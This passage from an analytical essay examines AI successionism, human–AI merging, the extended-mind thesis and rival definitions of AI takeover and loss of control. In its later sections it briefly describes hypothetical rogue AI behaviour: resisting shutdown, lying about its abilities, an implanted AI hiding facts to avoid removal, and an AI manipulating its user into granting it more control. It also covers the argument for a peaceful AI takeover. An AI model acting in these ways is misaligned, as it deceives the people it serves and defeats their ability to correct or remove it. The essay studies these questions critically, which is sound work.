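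Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, Hanson's premise that human values would drift until we found the future worthless, even after full reflection. Unlike Hanson, he concludes that this gives people who care about the future more reason to steer it. Hanson's usual reply is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad of the process that produced their own values, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood everything. Aristotle might, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling later generations, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

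### An heir that feels nothing

Two of Alexander's imagined futures show how much depends on what our successors are like. In the first, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments, and make art that we could no more understand than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In the second, a machine that has no experiences and whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He hopes for successors that are conscious, exist as distinct individuals, and care about art, science and philosophy. He doubts that all of this will come automatically, because a machine with nearly any goal has a reason to study physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

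Hanson thinks joy and happiness are probably common among minds. He may be right, but we have no way to check, and if he is wrong the loss could be total. Uploads would be more likely to be conscious than AIs with a new design, because they would copy the one kind of organisation that we know goes with consciousness. But the dispute between Schneider and Chalmers shows that even uploads are not certain to be conscious.

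In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that we should give a future moral weight only if we find it recognisably human, even if its inhabitants are conscious. He treats this as a basic principle, reasoning that the further a civilisation departs from humans as they are now, the less able we are to judge what is good or bad in it. Under this principle, Alexander's happy galaxy would have no moral weight if its art and politics were strange enough.

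In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) defend a much more cautious kind of succession. They argue that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent our own extinction. They think a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on might be useful, but only if a catastrophe such as an incurable virus made extinction likely anyway.

### Who agreed to it?

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable, because if nobody can organise the world well enough to prevent succession, nobody can delay it until everyone consents. He also pointed out that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, which is true but gives little reason to reduce their influence further.

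Some people building AI do not seem to have chosen succession either. Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that a man who works on AI at one of the big labs told her he expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he was more afraid that everyone might die.

Merging would at least let people consent one at a time, though nobody could consent on behalf of neighbours who stayed as they were.

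### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks successionism, the view that AI is our rightful heir, is false and dangerous. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he mainly asks why people find it attractive. Many AI developers want to see themselves as good people but know the arguments that their work could be disastrous. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or don't want to end up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort, because in its account the developer is a hero and the future turns out well. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt this view to be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI.

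He thinks the ideology draws on other beliefs and attitudes. People who have learned to oppose racism may come to feel that preferring humans is another form of bigotry, and those who despair of human cruelty may find the replacement of humans less sad. Chatbots could also strengthen the ideology, since people may defend the ones that claim to be conscious.

This explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations and a theory of how ideas spread, not with evidence about how AI developers came to their views. He acknowledges that it would not show that they are wrong. The same explanation works just as well for merging, which also lets AI developers believe that their work will turn out well for humanity.

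Kulveit's direct objections are in an appendix. Most people want their own children to inherit the future, so successionists would probably have to use force or trickery. Humans could also become much wiser, individually and together, before making an irreversible decision. And he accuses successionists of switching between the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable and the ambitious claim that whatever succession we are likely to get will be good, when arguments for the first do little to support the second.

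### A bridge or a remnant

Some advocates see merging as a way for humans to take part in the succession. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but want posthumans to take over from our species, and want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, created through merging or uploading. On this account, merging is a form of succession, even if the people who want it would never call themselves successionists.

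Alexander includes cyborgs in his happy galaxy, but he doubts they would matter much. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He suspects that any similar period for AI in general would end before anyone knew how to merge. A few eccentric rich people might eventually do it, but they would be almost as far behind the AIs as everyone else.

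Musk's recent remarks could fit either position. In 2017 he wanted AI to become another layer of the human mind. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers thought he meant that machines should replace us, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk did not say whether any humans, merged or not, would also travel to the stars.

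## The view that there is no line between human and machine

Moravec and Hanson disagree with their critics about whether machines should inherit the future, but both sides assume that humans and machines are separate parties. Some philosophers and scholars in the humanities reject that assumption. They argue that people have always thought with the help of things outside their bodies, so there was never a purely human controller from whom an AI could take power.

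This view complicates the idea of a takeover, which seems to require an earlier time when humans held power by themselves. A finance minister setting a tax in 1950 depended on ledgers, printed tables and clerks with adding machines, and without them he could only have guessed. If he still counts as a human in control, we are treating those tools as part of the human side. A minister who depends on an AI model might then differ from him only in degree, and it is hard to say at what degree humans lose control. On this view, the merge began at least as early as writing, long before the phones and social media to which Altman traced its start.

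### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that minds reach beyond the head comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. David Chalmers is the philosopher who imagined Dave's silicon circuits, and Andy Clark has become a leading defender of the extended mind. (They list themselves in order of how strongly they believe the thesis, which puts Clark first.)

Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can imagine a shape turned through 90 degrees, which takes about a second, or press a button to turn it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, instead of imagining the turn. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. What the implant does seems to be part of her thinking.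 The button does the same job, and they argue that its being outside the skull is no reason to treat it differently.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

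They then add Twin Otto, whose brain and body are exactly like Otto's. Twin Otto once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. The two men believe different things, though they differ only in what is written in their notebooks.

Clark and Chalmers do not think that everything a person looks up is part of her mind. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
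2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may pick up beliefs subliminally or through tampering with their memories. They also leave open whether Otto believes an entry that somebody else has slipped into his notebook. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them, and trusting, a description that now fits many people.

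Clark and Chalmers claim that some beliefs and some thinking extend outside the head, but they allow that experience may depend only on what happens inside it, so their thesis doesn't imply that notebooks are conscious. Even this limited claim is controversial. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival view, embedded cognition, whose supporters deny that anything in a person's surroundings is literally part of her mind. On that view, the notebook only helps Otto to think. He depends on it on either view, and if someone else could take it away, that dependence matters more than whether the notebook counts as part of his mind.

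### Clark on cyborgs and chatbots

Clark argued in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) that people don't need implants to be cyborgs, because they naturally join up with tools. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) cites the book for the idea that building and using extended systems, which combine people with their tools, is at the root of our distinctive success as thinkers. If so, refusing all outside help doesn't make someone more purely human.

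Clark still gives people priority over their tools. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes his view that the organism, and especially its brain, remains the core of an extended system and "currently the most active element". Otto's notebook does nothing until he opens it, but in the implant case the AI does most of the citizen's reasoning, so her brain may no longer be the most active element. The same article challenges Clark's view by proposing "human-extended machine cognition", in which a machine could be at the centre and people could be among the resources it uses. So even if a person and an AI form a single system, it may not belong to the person.

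Who starts an exchange may also matter. Smart and colleagues built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of his publications into passages and stored them in a database. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest in meaning and passes them to one of OpenAI's language models. Without the database, and with only its standard instructions, the model answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. With the database, it correctly identified Otto as the man with the notebook.

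Smart and colleagues concluded that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system, although the database seems to serve as its notebook. One of their doubts was that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app looks things up without a request from the model. By the same standard, an AI assistant that makes unrequested suggestions is less like Otto's notebook than one that waits for a question.

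Generative AI can also influence what people want to do, whereas Otto already wants to see the exhibition when he looks up the address. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use "midtended" for hybrid processes that fall between intending something oneself and extending one's mind with an outside aid. For example, someone who lets a model finish her emails may find that she has made a promise she had not thought of making. *The extended hollowed mind* adds that it is misleading to compare language models with calculators and search engines when the models do the synthesis and argument, because users can then skip the effort that would have taught them to reason.

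Clark himself saw "a very large gulf" between human understanding and anything AIs had achieved (*What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, 2024). He argued that people learn what causes what by acting, as he does when he treads on his cat's tail and she scratches him, whereas chatbots had only read about such things. This argument is dated because AI agents now run programs, use websites and respond to the results. His point that brains also have to keep a body alive holds up better. In any case, someone can think that minds extend into tools without thinking that the tools have minds.

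### Critical posthumanism and uploading

Critical posthumanists question the line between human and machine for political and historical reasons. In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 2016), first published in 1985, the feminist scholar of science Donna Haraway wrote that we are already cyborgs, "hybrids of machine and organism". She thought that the boundaries between humans and animals, organisms and machines, and the physical and the non-physical had become leaky. Modern machines, for instance, had blurred the difference between things that develop by themselves and things that someone designs.

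Haraway thought a cyborg world might bring "the final imposition of a grid of control on the planet", or might be one where people no longer feared their kinship with animals and machines. She wanted her readers to keep both possibilities in view. She also drew attention to people who tend to be left out of talk about "humans and machines", such as the women who made computer chips in Asian factories.

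None of this supports uploading. Haraway called the idea of a self "untied at last from all dependency, a man in space" an "awful" end point of Western thought. An upload free of illness, ageing and the need for other people would come close to that self. She also wrote that we have all been injured and need regeneration, not rebirth.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles criticised uploading in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She begins with Moravec's robot surgeon and asks how anyone came to believe that a mind could leave its body and remain the same. Part of her answer concerns the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in the 1940s defined information in terms of the probabilities of messages, ignoring what they meant and what carried them. This definition was useful to telephone engineers, but it also made it easier to imagine information without a body, and then to imagine the mind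 as information of this kind. Hayles objects that information always exists in some material form.

That objection alone does not rule out uploading, because an upload would also have a material form, a computer. To rule it out, Hayles also needs her claim that human thought depends on having a human body. Moravec conceded part of this by giving his uploads simulated bodies, though he expected the uploads to discard them later.

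In *The Posthuman* (2013), the philosopher Rosi Braidotti criticises the "Man" of European humanism, an ideal that was meant to represent everybody but in practice excluded most people, including women and the colonised. The people it excluded have less reason to mourn it. Braidotti wants to replace it with a subject formed by its relations with other people, other species and technology. This subject still has a body and lives in a particular place, so her view, like Haraway's and Hayles's, is not an argument for uploading. She also criticises an economy that treats living things as a source of profit, and doesn't assume that blurring a boundary makes anyone freer.

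If these writers are right that people were never self-contained, critics of merging cannot argue that a self-contained human needs protecting from it. But supporters of uploading have the same problem, because they want to move a self-contained person into a computer.

### A notebook that someone else rewrites

Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself. Suppose instead that a woman has relied on an AI model for three years for decisions about her money, health and vote, and the vendor then replaces it with a new version under the same name. On Clark and Chalmers's account, whether the model is part of her mind depends on how well it meets the conditions that Otto's notebook met.

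The model is still a constant in her life because she consults it whenever it is relevant, though only the service has stayed the same. An occasional outage would not matter much, just as Otto keeps his beliefs when he showers without his notebook and Inga keeps hers while she is asleep.

Access is easy too, since she carries the model on her phone. Typing is slow, but Clark and Chalmers think a slow connection doesn't prevent something from being part of the mind. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose biological memory has a poor link to the rest of her brain, and argue that Lucy still believes whatever she can retrieve without a struggle. If they are right, the faster link that Musk wants could make an AI much more useful without making it any more a part of its user's mind.

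Her trust is automatic only if she acts on the model's answers without checking them. Oddly, this means that the more careful she is, the less the model counts as part of her. In the implant case, the less often a citizen overrides her AI, the more it resembles part of an extended mind rather than a tool. After the update, the woman's trust rests on the record of a model she no longer uses.

The new model fails the condition of past endorsement, because its answers do not depend on her having approved them earlier. Most of the old model's answers failed it too, because a generative model composes answers that its user has never seen. The exception is anything she saved herself, such as notes about her medicines. Engineers can store documents separately from a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), as with Digital Andy's database, so her notes might survive the update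 word for word, although the new model could interpret them differently. She may also have agreed to automatic updates, but that does not mean she endorsed the answers the updated model gives.

If past endorsement is necessary, her saved notes may be part of her mind, but the model is not. She has come to depend on something outside herself that another party controls. If past endorsement is unnecessary, the model may well be part of her mind, and the vendor changed some of her beliefs while she slept, so that she now differs from her earlier self as Twin Otto differs from Otto. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with their person. On this reading, the update resembles brain surgery she did not ask for. Counting the model as part of her mind therefore makes the vendor's power over her look worse.

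A defender of the model could point out that brains change overnight too, and that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's memory. Clark and Chalmers mention the surgeon and argue that the mere possibility of tampering is not enough to deny her the belief. But vendors change their models routinely, and they decide what to change, whereas no company decides what Inga forgets in her sleep.

### Who controls the outside part

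The main objection to the view that there is no line is that power can shift from one side of a boundary to the other even when the boundary is blurred. One country can invade another even if nobody has agreed exactly where the border runs. Similarly, we can ask who is able to change the external part of an extended mind, who can switch it off, and who profits from it without first deciding where the person stops. Otto controls his own notebook, whereas a vendor controls its AI model, and people with implants may depend on a manufacturer in much the same way.

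The vendor's interests may differ from the user's. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, warn that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge people towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. The effect could be large even if nobody noticed it. If ten million people each ask a model 40 questions a day, and an update changes one answer in fifty, each person gets a changed answer less than once a day on average. But the update changes eight million answers a day in total, and the vendor could push them all in the same direction, whereas tampering with Otto's notebook would mislead only Otto.

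This also suggests a difference between the minister of 1950 and one who relies on an AI model. The 1950 minister's clerks could have misled him, but his files had no interests of their own, and no outside firm could have rewritten them all overnight.

Those who deny the line can accept all of this and reply that the dispute is about ownership and dependence, not species. The vendor's owners are human. If they abuse their position, some humans have gained power over others, as landlords and employers often have, and calling it a machine takeover would hide who was responsible. Haraway's essay supports this reply. She expected those seeking control to concentrate on interfaces and "rates of flow across boundaries", and she wrote of "the social relations of science and technology" to stress that a technological system depends on relations among people. If the woman owned her model, ran it on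 her own computer and chose her own updates, she would be just as closely joined to a machine, but most of the objection would disappear.

The reply works well for a model that does what its owner wants, but less well for an AI with goals of its own. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs might be stored partly in another person, for instance in an unusually interdependent couple. A husband who remembers everything for his wife may be part of her extended mind, but he can still lie to her or leave. An AI with its own goals would be more like the husband than the notebook, so it could be part of a person's mind and still act against that person. Owning the computer it ran on would not necessarily protect them. If such systems also came to run the vendors, an AI would control the outside part of the person's mind.

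## What makes a transfer of power an AI takeover

Two people can agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether AI took over, if one is thinking of who ended up with power and the other of how they got it. Both would call it a takeover if AIs killed the people who made them. They might well disagree about a merger, because people could willingly hand over power, a little at a time, to something that was partly themselves.

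### Barnett's society

In his 2024 post *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith wrote about avoiding "a bad sort of takeover" by misaligned AI systems. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, replied that he couldn't tell what Carlsmith meant by "takeover". He described an imaginary society and asked whether it would count as one.

In this society, AIs are equal to humans before the law. They can hold office and write laws, and no human owns them. They are sentient and extremely competent, and most humans regard them as people, although most of their goals seem alien. Over time they lawfully acquire the vast majority of the wealth, political power and social status. Humans continue to live well. Many upload themselves, expand their minds, and often stop calling themselves human. Barnett asked whether this was an AI takeover and, if so, whether it was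 a bad one. He also asked whether the AIs were aligned, whether the humans were disempowered, and whether the outcome was good or bad for humanity.

In what he called a first pass at definitions, Carlsmith defined an AI takeover as any scenario where AIs that "aren't directly descended from human minds" end up with most of the power or resources. This excludes brain emulations, or uploads. A takeover is bad if the AIs achieve it by strongly violating the norms of human cooperation, for instance through violence or law-breaking. It is also bad, whatever the method, if the future ends up with very little value.

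Carlsmith's verdict therefore depended on how much power the uploads held and what the AIs' strange goals would lead to, neither of which Barnett had specified. If the other AIs held most of the power, as Barnett seemed to intend, this was a takeover and the humans were disempowered, even if they kept a little power and the future was excellent by many human standards. If the AIs' goals led to an almost worthless future, Carlsmith would call the takeover bad even though nobody had broken a law. He would also call the AIs misaligned, since by "aligned" he mostly meant that an AI does not seek power in problematic ways, given the options it has. If the future was valuable, he would say that the takeover was not bad and the AIs were aligned.

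It is a little odd to call law-abiding AIs misaligned because we would dislike how they used their wealth. Carlsmith acknowledged this difficulty and said Barnett's comments were pushing him towards a narrower focus on uncooperative takeovers. On that view, the AIs in Barnett's society have done nothing wrong, whatever their goals.

Barnett has since written in favor of a peaceful AI takeover. He objects to AIs taking power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, for humans to transfer power willingly through law and trade. Another commenter asked him about AIs that legally buy up farmland until large numbers of people cannot feed themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad, whether AIs or humans did it, but thought it unlikely. He expects automation to create so much wealth that people could live on dividends, welfare, charity, family support and the few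 jobs where customers prefer a human. This argument is more convincing for manufactured goods than for land, because automation can greatly increase the supply of manufactured goods but not of land.

### Where ancestry leaves hybrids

Carlsmith's 2024 definition classifies minds by descent. That works for a new upload and for an AI that engineers built from scratch. But a human–AI hybrid comes partly from a human and partly from engineers, and the definition has no rule for which part counts.

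How we classify hybrids could easily change the verdict on a whole society. Suppose that hybrids hold 60 per cent of the power, AIs with no human part hold 25 per cent, and unmerged humans hold 15 per cent. If any human ancestry makes a mind human, humans hold 75 per cent and there has been no takeover. If only wholly human minds count, humans hold 15 per cent and there has been a takeover. We could also divide each hybrid's power between its parts. If the AI part does nine-tenths of the processing and we credit it with nine-tenths of the power, AI holds 79 per cent. But the human part could be in charge while doing little of the processing, just as the owner of a firm may do little of its work. We could instead count a hybrid as human when its human part is in charge. That seems sensible, but it makes the test depend on control rather than ancestry.

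Descent is also a poor guide to uploads that have changed a great deal. Imagine an upload that replaces its modules one by one until it runs exactly the same program as an AI that some firm designed. The two would govern the world in exactly the same way, but under Carlsmith's definition only rule by the AI would count as a takeover.

In the 2025 revision of *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith explains that he treats uploads as humans because by default they inherit human motivations and ways of thinking. This is a good reason to exempt a new upload, but it gets weaker each time the upload rewrites itself. Carlsmith adds that we would want different standards of trust for anyone, human or not, whose capabilities had grown.

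In the same essay he redefines the outcome he wants to avoid as a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. An AI has gone rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. He prefers "loss of control" to "AI takeover", which suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AIs with different aims could end up with all the power while fighting and trading among themselves, much as humans came to dominate other species without a plan.

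A voluntary transfer of power, however large, is not a loss of control in this sense if nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made it. Barnett's society probably counts as a takeover under the 2024 definition, but it does not count as a loss of control under the 2025 one. Carlsmith doesn't think every voluntary transfer is therefore safe or good. AIs that people have already put in charge of the courts and the police can do far more damage if they later go rogue.

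The 2025 definition deals with some hybrids better because it does not require us to decide whether the hybrid as a whole is human. If the AI part of an implant hid facts from its owner to stop her from removing it, it would have gone rogue, even though it was inside her skull. Carlsmith lists brain–computer interfaces and uploads as kinds of "enhanced" human cognition, which might provide the benefits of superintelligence without superintelligent AI agents. An implant connected to such an agent would defeat that purpose.

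But his definition depends on what the user intended, and an AI that does most of a user's reasoning also helps form her intentions. If it persuades her to give it more control, and she sincerely wants this, it has only done what she intended. Carlsmith acknowledges that the line between persuasion and manipulation can be unclear. He expects that preventing the flagrant cases will help a lot and that borderline cases will often matter less, though he allows that some could have very high stakes. This may be right for separate humans and AIs, but in a close merger borderline cases could happen every day.

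### Takeover as seizure

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) uses "takeover" more strictly, to mean that AI systems actively seize power and humanity loses power as a result. He does not count cases where a small group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else, or where the spread of AI makes the world too complex for humans to understand and shape, though he considers both worth worrying about.

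Bales also points out that showing AIs would gain power does not show that humans would lose it. He describes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, with things like food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. If a single human dictator decided everything, most people would have no say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense.

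Merging could prevent incapacitation but cause disenfranchisement. The implant in the first test case lets a citizen do much more than she could before. But if everyone in power had such an implant, and the AI parts were making the decisions, humanity would be disenfranchised. Supporters of merging who stress how capable merged people would be address the fear of incapacitation, but not the fear of disenfranchisement.

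Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach to explain why power over someone is not always domination. The coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but she has their consent and uses her power to help them. An AI layer might likewise guide its owner with the owner's consent and for the owner's benefit. Bales is mostly neutral about what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly matters whether the powerful party could ignore people's interests or act against them. By that standard, an AI layer that could override its owner might dominate her even if it never did so. Bales, however, focuses on power that AIs actually use.

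Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to have extremely great power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. But merging might reduce the power required, because an AI that shared a president's brain could act through her or change what she wanted, without having to overpower her government. In a footnote, Bales says that he does not count it as disenfranchisement when AIs influence civilisation by shaping what humans believe and prefer, but that it raises similar issues. This kind of influence might be the main issue in a society of hybrids.

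### Losing power without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power without anyone seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems have also always needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they could not neglect people entirely without collapsing. We tend to overlook this second reason because it has always been present.

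AI could remove the need for firms and states to rely on people. Competition would push firms to delegate decisions to AI, and a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. These effects reinforce one another, because firms that profit from replacing people can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think humans might eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even if no AI ever plotted against them.

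They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose that the economy becomes twenty times as large while human income doubles. If humans began with all the income, they now have a tenth of it. They are disempowered in the relative sense because they no longer control most of the economy, though they might not notice because their lives keep getting better. Disempowerment becomes absolute if humans can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Barnett's society is disempowered only in the relative sense, and he and the commenter disagreed about whether it would stay that way.

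Merging could protect people by keeping them at work, because a state that needed its merged citizens would have a reason to look after them. That reason would last only as long as the human part was useful, which merging does not guarantee. If the AI part could do the same work in a data centre, officials would have no more reason to protect hybrids than to protect anyone else whom AI had replaced.

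The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios like this one are unlikely to unfold as described. He thinks they present technology as the driver of history and leave out the people who might resist it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, he says, each feedback loop makes matters worse and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies react. Just as depositors can bring down a sound bank by believing it is about to fail, people who expect AI to take their jobs or their vote may organise against it long before it could take either. Jedlička calls a rupture caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks some of the most consequential disruptions may come from these ruptures and not only from the technology itself.

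Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, but reply that states and cultures might not be able to protect people economically, because economic power influences both. Jedlička is right that this is only one possible outcome, though he doesn't estimate how often resistance succeeds. His criticism is about how likely gradual disempowerment is, not whether a society that had gone through it would have lost power to AI.

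Merging complicates Jedlička's argument because it could start the kind of conflict he expects or remove many of the people who would otherwise have resisted. A ban on implants would set unmerged people against merged ones. But people resist only if they see themselves as having something to defend, and someone whose own mind is half AI may not join a movement against AI.

### The official definition

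The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also uses the term loss of control. It defines this as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes this definition in full.

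Losing control of an AI is different from AI holding most of the power. An AI could escape everyone's control and never achieve much, or it could run an entire country under the firm control of a dictator. In the second case, a human has gained power through AI, but humans have not lost control of the AI. The same is true when a company quietly steers millions of people through their implants.

The answer also depends on who counts as "anyone". If uploads are people, a world that they govern is under someone's control. The citizen's implant is under her control as long as her override works. The joined mind is harder to classify. If it counts as someone, it controls its AI part, but if only the separate humans count, nobody controls that part. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that work on the subject often fails to explain what control is or what it means to have it, and merger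 makes that omission much more serious.

Official documents also count some transfers of power without a seizure as loss of control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the 2025 edition of the international report distinguished active loss of control, where AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both in its definition if there is no clear path to regaining control. Under that definition, Barnett's society would count as a loss of control if humans could not recover their position, but Carlsmith's 2025 definition excludes it.

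Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the research organisation Apollo Research compared many such definitions in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025) and found no consensus. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, and others only a sufficiently capable one. Some allow that humans might regain control. Stix and colleagues suggest grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. They reserve the highest grade for events such as human extinction and leave out disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. Leaving it out is reasonable for planning emergency responses, but it means the scale does not cover a peaceful transfer of power to contented hybrids.

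The international report says that the danger from an AI depends partly on its access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, and on its permissions, meaning what it is authorised to do. For example, it says models could not reliably pass identity checks, which they might need to do to rent cloud computers. An AI that was part of a citizen could pass them with her passport. It could also open accounts, sign contracts and vote wherever she could, so a merger would give it permissions that a cautious government might never grant to a separate machine.

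### How forecasters count uploads

People who forecast human extinction need definitions precise enough to check whether it has happened, and these definitions mostly ignore posthumans. *The Extinction Tournament*, an account of a large forecasting contest, reports that "extinction" meant a fall in the human population below 5,000. If ten billion people uploaded their minds and 4,000 stayed biological, humanity would be extinct under this definition only if uploads don't count as human.

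In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about "existential catastrophe", which included unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Jhrosenberg, who answered questions about the study, said that collapse meant either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a human population below one million, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. The team had wanted a broader definition but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia or for the destruction of humanity's potential. A prosperous world of uploads would be well above the economic threshold, but it would fall below the population threshold if fewer than a million biological humans remained and uploads did not count.

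The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told the team that their definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because he saw no reason for the economy to collapse. He proposed asking what the people who gave up power had intended. AI control would count as a catastrophe if nobody had meant the AIs to be successors, or if someone had appointed them and would later think it would have been much better to keep control or align them better. This improves the definition for mergers because it allows for chosen successors who disappoint the people who chose them. But people who have merged with their successors may no longer be able to give an independent opinion.

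On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2 per cent in late 2025. The site covers uploading separately, in a question by will_aldred (2024) and in another about how many "digital people" there will be five years after AGI, if there are any. The central forecast was 375,000, with a range from 659 to 377 million. This separation works while uploads are few, but if most of humanity uploaded, nobody could interpret the extinction forecast without first deciding whether uploads count as human.

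If a bet on human extinction counted digital minds as survivors when they were conscious or morally valuable, people who disagreed about morality would disagree about who had won. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate survival from moral value. They define extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, and permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of humanity's influence over civilisation, with no realistic way to restore it. They add that delegation alone is not disempowerment if people can still replace the system or revise the arrangement. A removable implant might pass this test, but destructive uploading could not be reversed because it destroys the original brain.

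Under these definitions, a low forecast of extinction is no evidence that humans will keep power. In the upload case, billions of biological humans could still be alive in a booming economy, so all of these extinction questions would resolve as "no".

### Does consent make it legitimate?

Barnett approves of transfers of power that people make willingly, and Carlsmith's later definition of AI takeover excludes them. This exclusion may be too broad, depending on why people merge with AI.

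Suppose Ana and Ben are lawyers who compete for the same clients. Each can get an implant containing an AI that does most of the reasoning. The numbers below measure how well their lives go, with Ana's number first.

| | Ben stays as he is | Ben gets an implant |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana stays as she is** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana gets an implant** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only Ana or only Ben has an implant, that person takes most of the clients. If both have one, they share the clients as before, but each now depends on a manufacturer and has given up much of the interesting work. Ana does better with an implant whether Ben stays as he is (4 rather than 3) or gets one too (2 rather than 1), and the same is true for Ben. Both therefore get implants and end up with 2, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

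Nobody has deceived or threatened Ana or Ben, so their choices are voluntary by Carlsmith's standard. But Ana agreed only to her own implant, and nobody asked her about Ben's. Hers adds one point to her payoff whatever Ben does, and his subtracts two whatever she does. Both would sign an enforceable agreement that neither would have an implant, even though each freely chose one.

Their consent shows that the surgeon did not wrong them, but not that they accept the world they have ended up in. If millions of people made the same choice, and the AI parts of their minds came to make most of society's decisions, power would have moved to AI without anyone having agreed to the transfer. For such a transfer to be legitimate, people would at least need a chance to decide on it together, with a real option to refuse.

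Ana and Ben might restrain each other without a formal agreement. Ana could go without an implant for as long as Ben does, and get one at once if he does. Over a forty-year career, Ben would gain one point for each year he was ahead and lose one for each year after she caught up, so going first would benefit him only if his lead lasted more than twenty years. Ana's threat to follow works well if she can catch up quickly, but fails if an early lead keeps growing, as it could if merged minds improve themselves.

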